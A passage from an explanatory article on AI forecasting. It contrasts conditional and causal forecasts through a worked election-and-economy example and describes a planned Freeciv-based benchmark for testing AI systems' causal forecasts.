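Models have improved a lot since then, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts to customers. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual progress and thought AI systems were still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a new benchmark. Until it has results, the finding that AI systems match superforecasters applies only to ordinary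 questions.

People who ask conditional questions usually want to know about causes, which is harder still. Suppose someone asks in 2025 how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. Assume the winner has no effect on the economy, and the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be good or bad. Voters blame the Republican president for a bad economy, so the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. A bad economy in 2026 has a 70% chance of staying bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

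The correct conditional forecast is then a 53% chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and about 33% if the Republicans win. Someone who took this as advice on how to vote would be badly misled. The economy in 2026 is a hidden cause of both the election result and the later economy, which violates the assumption that nothing affects both the decision and the outcome. If the question also specifies the state of the economy in 2026, the forecast is either 70% or 20%, depending on that state, and is the same whoever wins.

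An AI system could in principle do this for many possible causes at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask of a human forecaster, but an AI system would only need more computing time. At least one company tries something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method can also correct only for causes that someone has thought to include.

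Causal forecasts are difficult to check because history can't be rerun. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing, and play it forward many times to see how much difference the change makes. They can then compare AI systems' ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with what happens in the game, including after decisions that the original player never took. But nobody inside the game reads the forecasts, so an AI system could forecast the game very well without having learned anything about how people react to what it publishes.
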